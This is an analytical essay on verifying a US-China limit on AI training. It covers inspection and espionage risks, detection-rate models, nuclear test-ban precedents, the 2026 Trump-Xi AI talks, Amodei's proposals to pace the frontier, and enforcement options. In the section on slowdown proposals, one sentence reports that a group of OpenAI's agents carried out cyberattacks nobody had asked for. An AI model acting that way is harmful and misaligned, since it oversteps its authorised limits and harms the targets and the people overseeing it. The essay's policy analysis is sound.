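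A large AI training cluster resembles a warship in some ways. It is an industrial installation that uses a lot of electricity, and its chips come from a few suppliers. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A monitor checking the size of a training run might also learn how a company builds its models and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power for war.

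The two countries would face unequal risks from inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a secretive state more than one with a free press and privately owned facilities, because inspectors would learn more in the secretive state that they didn't already know. This suggests that China would be more reluctant to admit them. But American companies also have secrets to lose, and if the United States is ahead, its methods are probably more valuable than China's.

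### Why better analysis may not help

If AI can detect a prohibited training run from a few anonymous records, inspectors need not enter the building. Daley accepts that this could help but argues that the same analysis would also extract more secrets from those records. A series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is. Anyone who combined the reports with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption might infer when the next model was due. The monitored country would also have to consider what its rival could learn in five years by using better AI to analyze the records it had kept.

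Daley describes a feedback loop in which fear of espionage leads a country to share less, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage. Better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder.

Better analysis is most useful when it is applied to evidence that countries can collect from outside. In the example, if analysts learn twice as much from each inspection, every 10 points of detection adds 0.4 to the value of breaking the deal, and the highest safe rate falls from 70% to 45%. Even a lead worth only 6 would then be too tempting for a deal to hold. But if better analysis of satellite images also raises unaided detection from 20% to 40%, the highest safe rate recovers to 65%, and a deal is possible again.

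Daley's main remedy is "filterability": the verification system should separate proof of compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what it revealed. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that the method would work against a government with its own intelligence agencies.

No measurement can settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much risk to accept. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, though nobody knew how practical this was. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year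 left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

Any threshold for AI training would invite similar arguments. Opponents of a deal can always describe another way to hide a training run, and they need not show that it is likely. Daley suggests testing monitoring methods jointly before negotiating positions harden, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the nuclear test ban. That work took two decades, so an AI version would have to move much faster.

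### How much a secret lead would be worth

The table shows that agreement becomes harder as a lead becomes more valuable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how valuable a lead would be. Their papers concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most important tasks.

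James Fearon, whose work on war introduced the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy or block nearly all its weapons on the first attempt, with no way to test the plan in real conditions beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. So even a country with a huge economic and military advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

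If Fearon is right, being cheated would harm a country but not destroy it. If the value of a secret lead in the example fell from 9 to 6, the required detection rate would drop from 80% to 50%, and a deal would become possible. But nuclear weapons protect a country less against lost markets or cyberattacks, so a lead could still be very valuable.

Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. That danger threatens both countries and gives them another reason to avoid a race. If it reduced the value of racing from 4 to 3 for each, the detection rate needed to deter cheating on a deal that gives neither side a lead, when a secret lead is worth 7, would fall from 67% to 50%. Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a series of games between the United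 States and China. In the simplest game, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a first strike makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes growing dangers to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

Repeated play makes competition worse in Root's model, which is surprising because the prospect of future cooperation usually helps agreements last. Competition may worsen because a country that fell far behind early would be unable to punish its rival later, the same problem that makes disarmament risky.

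Leaders will act on what they believe a lead is worth, even if Fearon's assessment is more accurate. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could lead a country to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. He describes three approaches to preventing this. A country can protect its AI facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer reassurance and rewards that make peace more attractive. The rewards could include greater transparency or shared technology.

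A monitored training limit would be one such reassurance, but it could also make an attack easier. A frightened rival would learn from a declaration that a large run is about to start, and may learn from inspections where it will happen. It is also harder to threaten retaliation for sabotage or a cyberattack, because the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible. The two countries would therefore need to protect their data centres while opening them to inspectors.

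### An alternative to limiting training

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. Nuclear missiles sit in large, visible silos and have no civilian use, but civilian and military AI are intertwined and often work the same way. Monitoring AI would therefore expose both economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

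They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easier to tell apart from civilian ones. Its members could require verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join because governments might pay more for compliant products and members could shut non-members out of valuable markets.

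The cartel might make later agreements on military AI easier to check, but it would not replace a training limit. A government worried about a rival's most capable model will worry about it regardless of whether a company or an army trained it. The commercial incentives are also weaker for a Chinese company that already expects to lose access to Western markets. Daley's proposal covers any sufficiently large training run, so it doesn't need to separate commercial from military uses, but it requires access to facilities that serve both.

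### What the governments have agreed

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Washington, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House and the Chinese State Council described these plans in almost identical words, except that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". Both governments expected the next exchange in November. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing approved of the dialogue.

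Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two governments expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

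Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders were due to meet once more in Miami in mid-December.

None of these agreements limits training. The incident channel relies on each government to report its own problems. A government may do so after an accident that threatens both countries, but it will not if it is cheating. The channel could still be a useful start, since officials who have exchanged a few warnings would know whom to call about a suspicious data centre. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways to verify them.

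Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent saw no conflict between the military agreement and competition over AI. A training limit would be harder to separate from that competition, because it would directly affect which country was ahead.

### Proposals to slow down

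In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. The essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The leaders of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

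The essay also proposed that Washington keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". One Chinese commentator objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, keeps both parts of that position. It supports both coordination with China on safety and export controls, and rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It proposes American legislation that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI.

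Anthropic also took some steps alone. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. The 14-day wait is also hard to use as an opening move towards China, because Chinese officials cannot check it and such a short delay would barely change their position.

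Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks an American slowdown alone would not be enough, because making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

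A pause in AI training by the United States would be the first step of a staged exchange. It would be more convincing than a speech because the United States would be giving something up. Washington could end the pause at any time, but it could not undo the progress China had made in the meantime. The pause would have to be long enough to convince Beijing and short enough to leave the United States with a lead if the talks failed, and the two governments may not agree on how long that is.

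Salib and a co-author, Simon Goldstein, would rely more on pressure. Salib argues that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. As with Libya, such a threat works only if Beijing believes that signing a deal would end it. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on computing power to "lock in" an American lead, and Chinese officials suspect that this is the controls' purpose.

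The two governments may also disagree about who would win a race. In the earlier example, a race is worth 4 to each country and a limit is worth 10 to them together. If Washington expected to get 6.5 from a race and Beijing expected 4, they would need 10.5 between them, and no division of the 10 could satisfy both. Bessent says China is probably "many years behind" in chips. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up sooner would want better terms than Washington thinks they deserve, even if both sides trusted the inspectors completely.

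### What either side could withhold

The most direct response to a broken limit is to start training again. Daley also suggests more intrusive inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. China can also cut supplies of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. It restricted exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and Washington was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

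| Response | Who could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resume training | Both | Ends the limit, and helps less if the other side already has a large lead |
| Stop selling AI chips | United States | It already withholds the best chips, and China is ordering few of the others |
| Restrict rare earths | China | Hurts industries unconnected with AI and may restart the trade war |
| Cancel planned tariff cuts | Both | The cuts cover only about $30 billion of mostly non-sensitive imports from each country |
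| Demand more inspections | Both | Works only if the violator still wants to keep the deal |

American chips would give Washington more leverage if it sold more of them to China, because it cannot threaten to cut off a supply it has already stopped. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the best chip China could buy and that there was a "paucity of orders" for it as China developed its own. The United States could offer to relax its controls in stages while China kept to the limit, and could tighten them again after a breach, though China would keep the chips already delivered.

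Any of these responses would have to come before the prohibited model was finished. Daley writes that once a country has trained and copied a model, detection "provides information, not a warning". Suppose a prohibited run takes three months and deterring it requires a two-thirds chance of detection. Monitors with a 31% chance of noticing it each month would reach that level by the end of the run. But if the two governments need two months to agree on a response, only detection in the first month would leave enough time, and monitors would need a 67% chance of noticing the run in that month.

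The procedures in the 2015 Iran deal would be too slow. The 24 days allowed for access to a suspicious site and the 65 or so needed to restore UN sanctions would use up almost all of the three months. An AI agreement would need continuous records of each run, a quick way to challenge them and some penalties that took effect without further negotiation. But with automatic penalties, a faulty sensor or a misread record could end the agreement when nobody had cheated.

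A country could also get around the threshold without hiding a data centre. It could split a run among several companies or countries, each staying below the threshold, or use better algorithms to get a more capable model from a permitted amount of computation. Some models become more capable when they use more computation on each answer, without a new training run. The governments would therefore have to revise the threshold regularly, and either could use each revision to reopen the bargain.

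The United States would be in a stronger position than China if the deal collapsed. It probably has better models and certainly has access to better chips, so it could resume training faster. China's threat to resume training would therefore do less to deter an American breach, and export controls weaken that threat further. Beijing could threaten to restrict rare earth exports instead, but a limit that depended on them would tie AI safety to every trade dispute. China would probably need enough computing power to deter an American breach before it could trust the limit, and American policy is designed to deny it that power.
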